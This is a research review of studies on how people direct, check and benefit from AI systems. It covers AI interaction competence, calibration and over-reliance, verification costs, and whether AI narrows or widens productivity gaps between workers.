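Anand and Idan found no significant effect of grades (p = 0.59) or prior knowledge (p = 0.20) on how much students gained from ChatGPT. Students with higher AI Interaction Competence gained more (p < 0.05). Novices, defined as students with fewer than eight correct answers on the first exam, gained more than advanced students, but only if their competence was high. Anand and Idan concluded that AI had flattened traditional academic differences and created a new one.

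The statistics do not fully support this conclusion. A study of this size can easily miss a real interaction, so the results do not rule out that grades or prior knowledge made a difference. Showing that competence mattered more than grades requires comparing the two interactions directly, but Anand and Idan report neither that comparison nor the size of the competence interaction. They also randomised access to ChatGPT but not competence, so the competent students may have gained more because they were more curious or persistent.

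### Problems with the experiment

Twenty students left the control group before the final exam, while only nine left the ChatGPT group. Anand and Idan interpret this as a sign that students valued ChatGPT. That may be right, but the departures also meant that the division between the remaining students was no longer fully random. If some strong students who were good with ChatGPT left because they couldn't use it, the highly competent students still in the control group would be weaker than average, and the study would exaggerate how much ChatGPT helps people like them. If weak students left instead, the control group's average would be too high, and the study would understate ChatGPT's overall benefit. The two groups were similar in the traits that Anand and Idan checked, but this doesn't rule out either possibility.

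The exam was also about language models, so spending nine hours with ChatGPT gave students direct experience of the subject, which it would not do for students of accounting. Students with high competence also tended to score higher on the first exam (a correlation of 0.46), so it is unusually hard in this study to separate skill with AI from knowledge of the subject.

The most serious problem is how Anand and Idan measured competence. They list AI Interaction Competence among the things students assessed in themselves in a survey before the experiment, but in their results they write that they inferred it from students' behaviour and never asked students to assess it. They don't describe any task from which they could have inferred it. If students did rate themselves, the main finding may be that confident or experienced ChatGPT users gained more from ChatGPT, which would be much weaker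 evidence of a separate skill.

### A roadmap for novices

Anand and Idan also randomly divided the novices in the ChatGPT group into four groups. One had no extra help, one had to study an extra hour each day, one could study together, and one received a roadmap of the essential topics with a suggested order. Novices with the roadmap averaged 0.45, compared with 0.38 for those without help. The extra hour made no difference, with an average of 0.37. Anand and Idan do not report results for the novices who could study together.

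The roadmap group's scores were also closer together, with a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.22 for novices who used ChatGPT without a roadmap. According to Anand and Idan, ChatGPT without a roadmap increased the spread among novices by about 47%, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.15 in the control group, which had no AI. The roadmap group's scores were therefore about as equal as the control group's. The roadmap seemed to help students with low competence most.

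The higher average and the larger benefit for less competent students are only suggestive, since each had a 5% to 10% probability of arising by chance if the roadmap had no effect. Anand and Idan don't report testing whether the difference in spread could also be due to chance. If these effects are real, they suggest that part of directing ChatGPT well is knowing what to ask about. But a list of the important topics in a field is also knowledge about that field, so the roadmap's success makes it harder to separate directing skill from subject knowledge.

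### Ability alone and ability with AI

A cleaner way to look for a separate skill is to measure how well the same people solve problems with and without AI. Riedl and Weidmann did this in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), using ChatBench, a public dataset covering 667 people and 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People first answered three questions alone, then nine more with a randomly assigned model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. They earned ten cents for each correct answer.

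People working alone answered 55.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone and 39% for Llama alone. After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, Riedl and Weidmann estimated that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. In their 2025 version, the gains were 29 and 23 points, so the exact figures depend on the analysis.

Riedl and Weidmann used item response theory, a method common in educational testing. It treats the log-odds of a correct answer as a person's ability minus the question's difficulty. They estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. This model was better than a single-ability model at predicting answers it had not been fitted to.

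Solo ability and ability with AI had a correlation of 0.34, but three questions are very few for measuring how well someone works alone. Among people who had answered six, the correlation was 0.64. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one quantity that the other predicts. Solo ability therefore fails to predict 88% of the variation in ability with AI if the lower correlation is right, and 59% if the higher one is. Riedl and Weidmann's cautious lower bound for this unpredicted share is 38%. The higher correlation deserves more weight because six questions measure solo ability better than three. It suggests that the two abilities overlap a good deal but are not the same.

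Some of people's gains from using AI must have come from how they questioned it and when they relied on it, not just from a willingness to copy its answers. Copying can help only when the AI is right, yet people also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone. People who did well with AI on the questions it could solve also tended to do well on those it couldn't, with a correlation of 0.80.

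AI also reduced the differences between people. The variance in ability was 59% lower with AI, so the standard deviation was about a third lower. A given advantage in solo ability improved performance less than half as much with AI as without it. Part of this is a ceiling effect, since someone who already answers nearly everything correctly has little room to improve. The part of people's ability with AI that was unrelated to their solo ability helped slightly more on questions the AI was good at. Riedl and Weidmann therefore argue that AI reduces differences in solo ability but amplifies differences in the ability to work with AI.

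This partly agrees with Anand and Idan, who also found that traditional advantages did not predict who gained. But ChatGPT increased the spread among their novices, while AI reduced it in ChatBench. The tasks may explain the difference, since people can paste a multiple-choice question into the chat, while a novice with three days and a chatbot has to decide what to ask.

### Thinking about what the AI knows

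Riedl and Weidmann also tested whether theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and intend, helps explain why some people work better with AI. Research on human teams suggests that people with this ability make better teammates. They had a language model rate people's prompts for signs that the writer had considered what the AI knew and could do. People with higher ratings did better with AI, but the ratings did not reliably predict how well they did alone. The difference between the two results was only just statistically significant. The ratings correlated at 0.22 with the part of people's ability that was specific to AI, so most of the variation in that ability remains unexplained.

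People also tended to get better responses on questions where their prompts showed more perspective-taking than usual for them. This is harder to explain by a fixed trait such as experience with AI. But the perspective-taking ratings were based on the prompts, and Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that a well-specified prompt may get a better response whether or not its writer thought about what the AI knew. Supplying context is also part of what directing skill means, so the finding may be partly circular.

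If perspective-taking does matter, directing AI may be a different skill from solving problems alone, but it may not be specific to AI. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) tested this more directly. It had 249 people lead teams of three followers, sometimes human and sometimes AI, in solving puzzles such as why a machine had broken down. Each follower had clues that the others lacked, so the leader had to ask questions to gather them.

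People who led AI followers well usually led humans well too. The correlation was 0.81 after correction for measurement error, and 0.69 once the researchers also controlled for leaders' puzzle-solving skill, intelligence and typing speed. In both settings, good leaders asked more questions and scored higher on tests of intelligence, decision-making and reading emotions, but did not differ from other leaders in education, age or gender. The AI followers played human teammates, though, which probably made the two tasks more alike than managing an office and using ChatGPT are. If the overlap extends to ordinary work, people who are already good at getting information from colleagues may have the same advantage with AI.

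### How to test for the skill

The easiest way to measure skill with AI is to ask people how good they are, and most of the established questionnaires do this. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, combined three studies in which a total of 2,765 German-speaking adults rated themselves and took an objective test. The correlation between self-ratings and test scores was about 0.06, with an uncertainty interval that included zero. All three studies came from one research programme, but Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, also found only low correlations among 288 Taiwanese teachers, some of whom overestimated their skill while others underestimated it.

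People sometimes judge themselves more accurately. Anand and Idan's students rated their own knowledge of machine learning, and their ratings correlated at 0.71 with their scores on the first exam. They may have found this easier because they had already learned from courses and exams how much they knew. Few people get such clear feedback on how well they use a chatbot.

Objective tests have a different limitation, since most of them measure knowledge about AI. One of Zhang and colleagues' questions asks teachers which classroom task best suits a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's output more varied. Someone could answer correctly and still write poor prompts. Still, Verí reports that scores on GLAT, a 20-question test of knowledge about generative AI, predicted students' performance on tasks done with AI better than their self-ratings did. Questions about realistic situations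 may work better still. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) describes a test in which US Navy and Marine trainees had to diagnose problems with AI systems. Their scores correlated well with their performance in a practical competition.

The most direct test gives people an AI system and grades the work they produce, but the AI may then do most of the work. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) defines the "AI floor" as the success rate of someone who simply submits the AI's output. If this rate is *c* and a candidate's chance of success is *P*, the task provides only 1 − *c*/*P* of the information about the candidate that it would if the AI always failed on its own. For example, if the AI alone succeeds 70% of the time and a fairly able candidate succeeds 85% of the time, the task provides about 18% of that information, and a test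 would need between five and six times as many such tasks to be equally precise. GPT-4o's 71% on the ChatBench questions is close to the floor in this example, and newer models would probably raise it further. Peh and colleagues are designing a test that avoids the problem, but they have not yet established that its scores validly measure how people work with AI.

In *CollabSkill*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to real work by giving 93 American freelancers tasks from their own occupations to complete with one of five AI agents, over 386 sessions. They used an automated grader to score the results and treated each score as the sum of the agent's skill, the worker's skill and chance. Working with an agent, the quarter of workers with the highest estimated skill produced better work than the agent alone in 74% of comparisons, while the bottom quarter did so in 27%. Scores tended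 to be higher when workers showed more habits from a list of recognised good ones, but not when they sent more messages.

The contrast between the top and bottom quarters is partly circular. Shao and colleagues used the same sessions, about four per worker, both to estimate each worker's skill and to compare the worker with the agent, so a few lucky scores could put someone in the top quarter and also count as wins. They also did not measure how well people worked without AI, so a good accountant and a good director of AI agents would look the same in their data. Verí found no validated test for individuals that covers the full range of skills needed to control AI agents, such as limiting their permissions and recovering from their mistakes.

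### Separateness, stability and teachability

The evidence that directing AI is at least partly a separate skill comes mainly from Riedl and Weidmann, since Anand and Idan's measure of competence is too unclear to add much. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a more extreme separation in a board game. Among 97 people, those who did better with AI help tended to do worse in rounds without it (a correlation of −0.31). But someone who let the AI choose every move could do well with help and learn little about the game. Doing well with AI is therefore not enough to show skill in directing it, especially when the AI performs well with little direction.

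There is less evidence on whether the skill is stable. Riedl and Weidmann call ability with AI a stable trait, but they mean that it was consistent across questions in one study. They did not test people again months later, and each person used only one model. The study's two models date from 2024, and someone who learned to get good answers from Llama-3.1-8B might have to change some habits to use a newer one. Shao and colleagues observed workers with different agents, but in too few sessions to establish how well any one worker's skill carries over from one agent to another.

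Training seems to help, at least in the short term. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a workshop improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task, although their ratings of their own skill barely changed. Anand and Idan recommend training sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, but they tested neither the sessions nor whether novices who had used the roadmap could later manage without it. Riedl and Weidmann found that perspective-taking varies from question to question, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests that people can sometimes direct AI better than they usually do.

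## Who can tell when an AI system is wrong?

Someone who directs an AI system well will usually get better output, but still has to decide whether to believe it. Mistakes in directing tend to be easy to spot, because the user can see when a reply is too long or misses the point, and can ask again. But to notice an invented figure, the user needs something to check it against, such as a test, a source or their own knowledge, and the effort this takes varies greatly from task to task.

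### Cheap and costly checks

Code is often easy to check. A programmer who asks for a function that sorts dates can run it on a list whose correct order she knows, and she will see a wrong result within seconds even if she could not have written the function. Formal proofs can be even easier to check. A program called a proof checker verifies every step, so people who can't follow a proof can still know that it is valid. Both still require some expertise. Tests catch only the mistakes that someone thought to test for, and a proof checker can't confirm that the theorem is the one people wanted.

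For some work, there is no shortcut to checking the answer. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) counted a radiologist's reading of a chest X-ray as correct if it agreed with the average judgement of five expert radiologists. Checking a reading to that standard takes more expertise than producing it. A business strategy may be harder still to check, since the company might not learn for years whether the advice was good.

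Whether people check an AI's work also depends on how often they expect it to be wrong. Suppose an undetected mistake in a report costs $100, and checking the report costs $32 of a worker's time and always catches the mistake. If the AI's reports are right 65% of the time, skipping the check costs $35 on average, so she should check. But if she believes they are right 70% of the time, she expects to lose only $30 by skipping the check, so she skips it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses the same two percentages in a mathematical model of workers' choices, in which this kind of overestimate can make workers rely on AI too much.

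### Calibration and over-reliance

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated person is 70% sure of each of a hundred answers, about seventy of them will be correct. Over-reliance means accepting an AI's answer that one should have rejected, and under-reliance is the opposite mistake.

Suppose an insurance officer and an AI each judge whether 100 claims are fraudulent. She is right about 65 and the AI about 75. They are both right about 50 and both wrong about 10, so they disagree on the other 40. The AI is right about 25 of these and she is right about 15.

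If she overrides the AI every time they disagree, she gets 65 decisions right. If she always accepts its answer, she gets 75. But suppose she feels sure of herself in 12 of the 40 disagreements, and is right in 10 of those. If she keeps her answer in those 12 and accepts the AI's in the other 28, she gets 83 right, more than either would alone.

An officer who knew only her overall accuracy, and so felt 65% sure of every answer, would be perfectly calibrated on average but could not tell which 12 to keep. It also matters whether people tend to reject the AI's correct answers or accept its wrong ones. An experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore uses questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) to compare how often people agree with the AI when it is right with how often they recover when it is wrong.

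### Knowing how good you are

Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, tested whether calibration predicts who gains from AI advice. They asked 732 people in the United States to estimate the probability that each of 160 people in photographs was over 21. They randomly chose 493 participants to see an AI's estimate for half the photographs. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone.

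The photographs without AI estimates provided a measure of each person's ability, meaning the share they got right, and of their calibration:

calibration = −|average confidence − share correct|

Perfect calibration is zero, and a person who is 76% confident on average but judges 65% of the photographs correctly has a calibration of −11 percentage points.

AI advice raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. People whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 1.4 points more than others of equal ability. People whose ability was one standard deviation higher gained 2.2 points less than others with equal calibration. People with low ability who knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points.

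About four in five participants working alone were overconfident. More confident people lost more on photographs where the AI was right, presumably because they overrode it, while less confident people lost more where it was wrong. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) likewise reports that people who overestimated their own performance relied less on AI.

AI advice narrowed the gap between participants at the 75th and 25th percentiles from 5.84 points to 3.86. Caplin and colleagues estimate that the gap would have fallen to 2.30 if everyone had been perfectly calibrated, because people with low ability also tended to be badly calibrated. This estimate is an extrapolation, since they randomised access to AI but not calibration. Some other trait of well-calibrated people, such as patience, may explain part of their larger gains.

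The pattern is weaker among professionals. Martin, one of Caplin's co-authors, analysed 227 radiologists who had read X-rays with and without AI predictions. Their accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it, so there was little gain to explain. Radiologists whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.49 points more from AI on average. This association was no longer statistically significant in several of Martin's further checks, including one with a finer measure of calibration.

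### A case that GPT-4 got wrong

In both of those studies the AI supplied only a probability. A chatbot also produces arguments, which can make a wrong answer more convincing. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested what happens when skilled people use a chatbot on a task it can't do. The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half did product-development tasks that suited OpenAI's GPT-4, and the model improved their work considerably. The other 373 worked on a business case the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without a lot of human guidance.

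These consultants had to advise a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. One group worked without AI, a second had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 and videos and documents on prompting it well.

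| Group | Chose the right brand | Average time | Coherence of the advice, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and prompting guidance | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Dell'Acqua and colleagues assigned the groups at random, so about 84% of the consultants with AI would probably have solved the case without it. At least one in seven of those with GPT-4, and one in four of those who also had the guidance, therefore seem to have failed a case that they could have solved. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) attributes these failures to over-reliance. GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed the clue in the interviews, and consultants followed its analysis.

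The group with prompting guidance did worst, which may be a sign that people can be good at directing AI without being good at verifying its output. But a difference this large between the two AI groups would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the guidance had no effect. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also don't establish why the guidance might have done harm. It may have made consultants trust GPT-4 more, or just work faster.

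Graders who did not know which brand was right gave higher coherence scores to consultants who had used AI, even among those who chose the wrong brand. A manager who judged the advice by how well it was argued would have tended to prefer the groups that were wrong more often.

The consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. A current model's answer would probably reflect the clue in the interviews. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that a new model can bring any given task within AI's abilities, but they do not report trying the case on one. They also used only one such case, so the experiment can't establish how often consultants meet tasks like it. It is still good evidence of how skilled people behave when a usually helpful system is wrong. Newer models are likely to make their mistakes on harder problems, which fewer people could have solved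 unaided, so the expertise needed to catch those mistakes may be rising.

### Checking less when the work looks finished

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with its Claude models from one week in January 2026. Automated classifiers checked each conversation for 11 behaviours that Anthropic regards as signs of skilled use. In 85.7% of the conversations, users built on earlier replies and refined the work instead of accepting the first response. Users in these conversations were 5.6 times as likely as those in the rest to question Claude's reasoning, and four times as likely to point out missing context.

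About one conversation in eight produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a program, a document or an interactive tool, and users behaved differently in those conversations.

| Behaviour | Difference in conversations with an artifact, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
| Giving examples | +13.4 |
| Pointing out missing context | −5.2 |
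| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Asking the model to explain its reasoning | −3.1 |

In conversations that produced artifacts, users directed Claude more and visibly checked its work less. Anthropic suggests that polished work may not seem to need questioning, but it also offers two less troubling explanations: accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing the look of an app, and users may check the work outside the conversation. The second is quite plausible for programs, because the easiest way to test one is to run it. The index also compares conversations, not people, so the users who made artifacts may be different people from those who didn't. And it covers only conversations with several exchanges, which leaves out anyone who accepted the first answer and stopped there.

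### Overestimating work done with AI

Light checking would do less harm if people knew which of their answers were doubtful. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) found that people have only a weak sense of this. In the study, 246 people in the United States answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, consulting GPT-4o at least once on each. They averaged 12.98 correct answers, compared with 9.45 for a much larger sample that had answered the same questions without AI in an earlier study.

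Participants believed they had answered 16.50 questions correctly. They rated their confidence at about 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong, so their ratings were little help in identifying which answers to recheck. Much of the error seems to have come from overestimating the model. Participants guessed that it would solve between 17 and 18 of the questions on its own, but it averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. By their own descriptions, 59% relied on it heavily, typically pasting in the question and taking the answer.

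People who rated their technical understanding of AI higher overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.21) and did no better on the questions. But Verí found such self-ratings to be almost unrelated to tested knowledge, so the correlation may mean only that people who rate themselves highly in one respect also do so in another. In a second experiment, with 452 people, Fernandes and colleagues offered a small payment for accurate self-estimates, and people still overestimated their scores.

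In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted how they would do on a six-question final test. On average, both the group with no AI and the groups that had used it did better than they had predicted. Feedback meant to make some participants reflect on their own thinking reduced how much of the work they handed over to AI, but did not significantly improve their predictions.

Practice alone may not correct people's beliefs about AI either. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimated how much time and effort AI would save them on simple tasks. Using AI on just two tasks increased this overestimate and made them more likely to use it again. The experiment was about when people turn to AI, not whether they accept its wrong answers, but one might have expected experience to improve both judgments.

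### Does expertise decide who can check?

If people can catch AI's mistakes only in subjects they already know well, AI will tend to reinforce existing hierarchies. Senior accountants and doctors will be able to use it safely, while their juniors will need supervision. The consultant experiment gives some support to this idea. Across all three groups, consultants who had been at the firm for a year or less were about 12 percentage points less likely to choose the right brand than longer-serving colleagues. Those who had already solved a similar case were about 11 points more likely to choose it. These figures include consultants without AI, so they measure who could solve the case and only indirectly who could catch GPT-4's mistake.

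Expertise was not enough, though. Many of the consultants who chose the wrong brand on GPT-4's advice had the knowledge to do better but did not apply it. They seem to have failed more through inattention or misplaced trust, which people might learn to avoid without years of professional training.

Caplin and colleagues are optimistic about calibration training. They cite experiments that improved calibration, some in less than an hour, and suggest combining such training with AI where teaching the underlying skill would be slow or expensive. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), people who had help calibrating their self-confidence made more accurate final decisions than the AI advising them, which was right 75% of the time, while people without that help did not. But the group that had help was already right 78% of the time before seeing the AI's advice, so better use of the advice can explain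 only part of its success. Feedback also failed to improve self-assessment in *Designing Against Deskilling*, and none of this work establishes that the benefits of calibration training last for years or carry over to checking a long report.

Some of the skill of checking AI output probably depends on existing expertise, and some can be learned separately. A short course might teach a junior accountant to distrust a polished answer and to recognise when she is out of her depth, but it won't teach her the depreciation rule that the AI got wrong. She could then avoid some costly mistakes by asking a senior colleague, though she would depend on that colleague as much as before. Her employer would have a reason to pay for the course. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which firms benefit most reliably from correcting workers' beliefs about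 AI when those workers trust it too much.

### Tests, citations and second models

Tools can replace some of this skill. One expert can write tests that let thousands of novices reject faulty code about as reliably as the expert could. An answer key does the same for other work. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had GPT-4 grade whether consultants picked the right brand, and its grades agreed with the human ones in more than 97% of cases. The same model had misled many of the consultants on that question, but as a grader it presumably had the correct answer in its instructions.

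Citations let people without expertise check some of an AI system's claims by reading the source. A person with no legal training can find out whether a court decision exists, and perhaps whether it contains the sentence the AI attributes to it. But citations help much less with omissions. A consultant's memo that recommended the wrong brand could still have cited every figure in the spreadsheet accurately.

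A second model helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Suppose two models each get 10% of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong, and a user investigates only the questions where they disagree. If their errors are independent, she will miss the 1% of questions that both get wrong. If they share half their errors, she will miss 5%. Independent errors also leave her with more to investigate, because the models will disagree on 18% of the questions.

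AI companies could also attach a reliability estimate to each answer, so that users know which answers to check. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), such an estimate is most valuable when a system has weak areas that users can easily avoid, and it loses value as the system becomes more reliable. People would still have to use the estimate well. Caplin's participants saw a well-calibrated probability from the AI for each photograph and had been told that the AI was more accurate than the average person. Even so, 68% of them did worse than they would have by copying the AI's probability every time.

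## Who gains most from using AI at work?

AI can narrow the gap between people by helping weaker performers more (levelling) or widen it by helping stronger performers more (amplification). If everyone in Caplin's experiment had copied the AI's estimates, levelling would have been complete, because they would all have ended up with the same score. Researchers have found both levelling and amplification, sometimes within a single occupation.

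### The first large studies

Most of the early evidence suggested that AI narrows the gap between less and more skilled workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents while their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies. The assistant was trained on successful agents' conversations, and *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) describes it as passing those agents' practices on to novices. During outages, agents who had used the assistant still worked faster than they had before getting it, so they seem to have learned some of these practices themselves.

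Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave writing tasks to about 450 college-educated professionals and let a randomly chosen group use ChatGPT. Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured how GPT-4 affected the consultants working on product development. Zheyuan Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments with 4,867 software developers. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) reports that the developers worked at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. They used GitHub Copilot, which at the time mostly suggested the next few lines of code.

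The figures in this table come from a summary by Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*

| Study | Average effect of AI | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 15% more issues resolved per hour | Novice or less-skilled agents gained 30% to 34%, and the most experienced gained little |
| Noy and Zhang | Quality up 0.45 standard deviations, time down 0.83 | People who had written less well without AI |
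| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 12.2% more tasks completed, 25.1% faster, quality up by more than 40% | The weaker half improved by about 43%, the stronger half by 17% |
| Cui and colleagues | 26% more tasks completed | Less experienced developers |

The AI systems in these studies are now several generations old, so the size of the gains is mostly of historical interest. The customer-support data come from 2020–2022, according to AI Native Landscape's summary of the study, *Generative AI at Work*, and the writers and consultants used models from 2023. The gains also varied between employers. According to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), Copilot raised developers' weekly pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft but only 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture.

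Percentage gains also make levelling look stronger than it is. Suppose the weaker consultants had scored 4 out of 10 on average and the stronger ones 6. Gains of 43% and 17% would raise those scores to about 5.7 and 7.0. The gap would shrink substantially, from 2 points to 1.3, but the stronger half would still be well ahead.

### A wider range of people

These studies mostly compared people in similar jobs or with similar schooling, and employers had already screened many of them for the abilities the work required. In late 2025, Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 to find out how AI affects the larger gap between people with more and less education. The less-educated group had finished high school but less than half of any further course. The more-educated group had finished at least half of a university or other post-school course, and most had completed it.

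Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business, such as a cafeteria. They had to study a short report with text, a chart and a table, then write a reply diagnosing the problem and proposing a solution. Some participants, chosen at random, got a brief tutorial and an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in the same window. Everyone could earn up to about $18, depending on how well they did.

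A language model scored the replies against a detailed rubric, with two-thirds of the marks for content and one-third for writing. Two economics students graded a tenth of the replies without knowing who had used AI, and the correlation between their scores and the model's was above 0.9.

In the table below, scores are in standard deviations, and zero is the average for less-educated people who worked without AI. Some gaps differ in the last digit because of rounding.

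| Outcome | Less education | More education | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score without AI | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Task score with AI | 1.242 | 1.382 | 0.139 |
| Found the root cause without AI | 49.5% | 64.7% | 15.2 points |
| Found the root cause with AI | 84.1% | 88.1% | 4.0 points |

AI closed about three-quarters of the gap in scores between more-educated and less-educated people. Less-educated people with AI did far better than more-educated people without it. The remaining gap was 0.139, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.31, so the data are compatible with no gap or with one more than half as large as the original.

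Cruces and colleagues argue that near-perfect scores alone don't explain why the gap narrowed, since scores with AI still varied a good deal. This is mostly convincing, but about 21% of more-educated people with AI scored in the top band, compared with 13% of less-educated people, so a harder task might have left a somewhat larger gap.

The experiment also made the assistant unusually easy to direct. The researchers had loaded the report into it beforehand, so participants did not have to work out which documents it needed. An employee with the same problem might have to realise that last month's sales figures matter, find them, and know that a delivery company had changed its prices. The result is strong evidence that AI can narrow an education gap when someone else has gathered the information it needs, but weaker evidence about work where gathering that information is much of the job.

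### What the chat logs add

Cruces and colleagues recorded the conversations of the 471 people who used the assistant. Users in both education groups sent about three messages each and asked for help with about 61% of the parts of the task. Around two-thirds of users asked the assistant to draft the reply.

More-educated and less-educated users differed more in how they organised the conversation. Among more-educated users, 21.6% deliberately split the work over several messages, compared with 14.1% of less-educated users. More-educated users also gave somewhat more detailed instructions about how the assistant should reason. They were more likely to open with a specific request (35.5% against 28.8%), but that difference could plausibly be due to chance.

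These habits can account for only part of the remaining gap. Users who opened with a specific request scored 0.58 standard deviations higher than users whose other habits were similar, and users who divided up the work scored 0.31 higher. If the habits caused all of these differences, the more-educated group's greater use of them would explain about 0.06 of the 0.139 gap.

Whether people used the assistant at all may have mattered as much. In the group with access, 86% of more-educated people used it, compared with 81% of less-educated people. Using it seems to have raised less-educated people's scores by roughly 1.8 standard deviations, so if they had used it at the same rate as more-educated people, their average would have been about 0.09 standard deviations higher. Both calculations are rough, because people who prompt carefully may also do other things well, but they suggest that the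 remaining gap could exist without a large difference in directing skill.

More-educated users were also less likely to paste in the AI's text as their whole answer (60% against 70%). Cruces and colleagues suggest that combining AI text with one's own writing may explain part of these users' advantage, but their data give this idea little support. People who pasted everything scored slightly higher on average than people who pasted only part, and considerably higher than people who paraphrased. GPT-4.1 may have left little for users to improve on this task.

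### After the AI was gone

Immediately after the task, participants summarised the cause of the problem for the boss and then answered two multiple-choice questions about the task, all without AI. The more-educated group led by 0.300 standard deviations among people who had done the task without AI, and by 0.200 among those who had used it. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.40), so the experiment does not establish that AI narrowed the gap in what people could do unaided.

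Having used AI did not lower either group's average in the follow-up, and it raised the less-educated group's average slightly, by 0.171. This gain came entirely from the summary question, as their multiple-choice answers were no better.

People who let the assistant do most of the work learned less about the problem if they hurried. Among participants who asked for help with more of the task than the median user, Cruces and colleagues found that slow and fast workers scored equally well on the task itself. In the follow-up, the slower ones scored 0.73 and the faster ones 0.07. Participants were not assigned a pace, however, and the slower ones may simply be more conscientious. The follow-up also came minutes later and concerned the same business, so it tested understanding and memory of one case, not the ability to solve another.

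A smaller experiment, published in the journal AI & Society in 2025, found that AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker student writers. Each student wrote one essay with AI and one without. Assessment software rated the essays written with AI higher on average, and weaker writers gained more. The researchers found no evidence that skilful writers used AI in more sophisticated ways. However, essays that draw heavily on the same model will tend to be similar in quality, so the narrower gap may reflect how much of the prose the AI supplied.

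### When stronger performers gain more

Most studies find that AI reduces inequality in output, but some find that it increases it. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten studies of AI at work, including the four early ones above. Seven found a reduction, and the other three, on investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating, found an increase.

The entrepreneurship study is probably the most important of these because its participants were running real businesses. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business mentor and found no significant average effect on revenue or profit. Entrepreneurs who had been doing well gained, while those who had been doing badly lost. According to Dang and Nguyen, the two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice but acted on different parts of it. For example, a mentor might suggest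 cutting prices, advertising more and adding a product, all of which sound reasonable. An owner with thin margins who picks the price cut could end up worse off than if she had never asked.

In a university debating competition, Antonio Roldán-Monés randomly gave some participants an AI tool, and the stronger debaters gained more. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, report that weaker debaters improved in clarity, while stronger ones improved in credibility, rhetoric, refutation and the superiority of their arguments. Using a good rebuttal takes more skill than reading out a clearer sentence, because the debater has to recognise when to use it.

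Research on software developers is split on whether experienced or newer developers gain more from AI. Simone Daniotti and colleagues studied more than 160,000 developers and found productivity gains mainly among experienced ones, with little sign of benefit for people early in their careers. Cui and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced developers. Their evidence on cause is stronger because they randomised access to Copilot, while Daniotti and colleagues observed developers who chose for themselves how to use AI. But Cui and colleagues studied only three large companies, while the Daniotti sample is far broader and includes more recent use.

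Studies of software developers also disagree. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a review from November 2026, found six papers that considered developers' experience. Five reported that junior developers benefit more. For senior developers, two reported smaller gains, one found no significant effect, one found that productivity fell, and one found that only experienced developers benefited. The best-known slowdown comes from a randomised trial by the evaluation organisation METR, in which 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on their own projects when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The tools are now old and the sample was very small, but the result illustrates how the productivity gap between workers can narrow because the strongest lose time.

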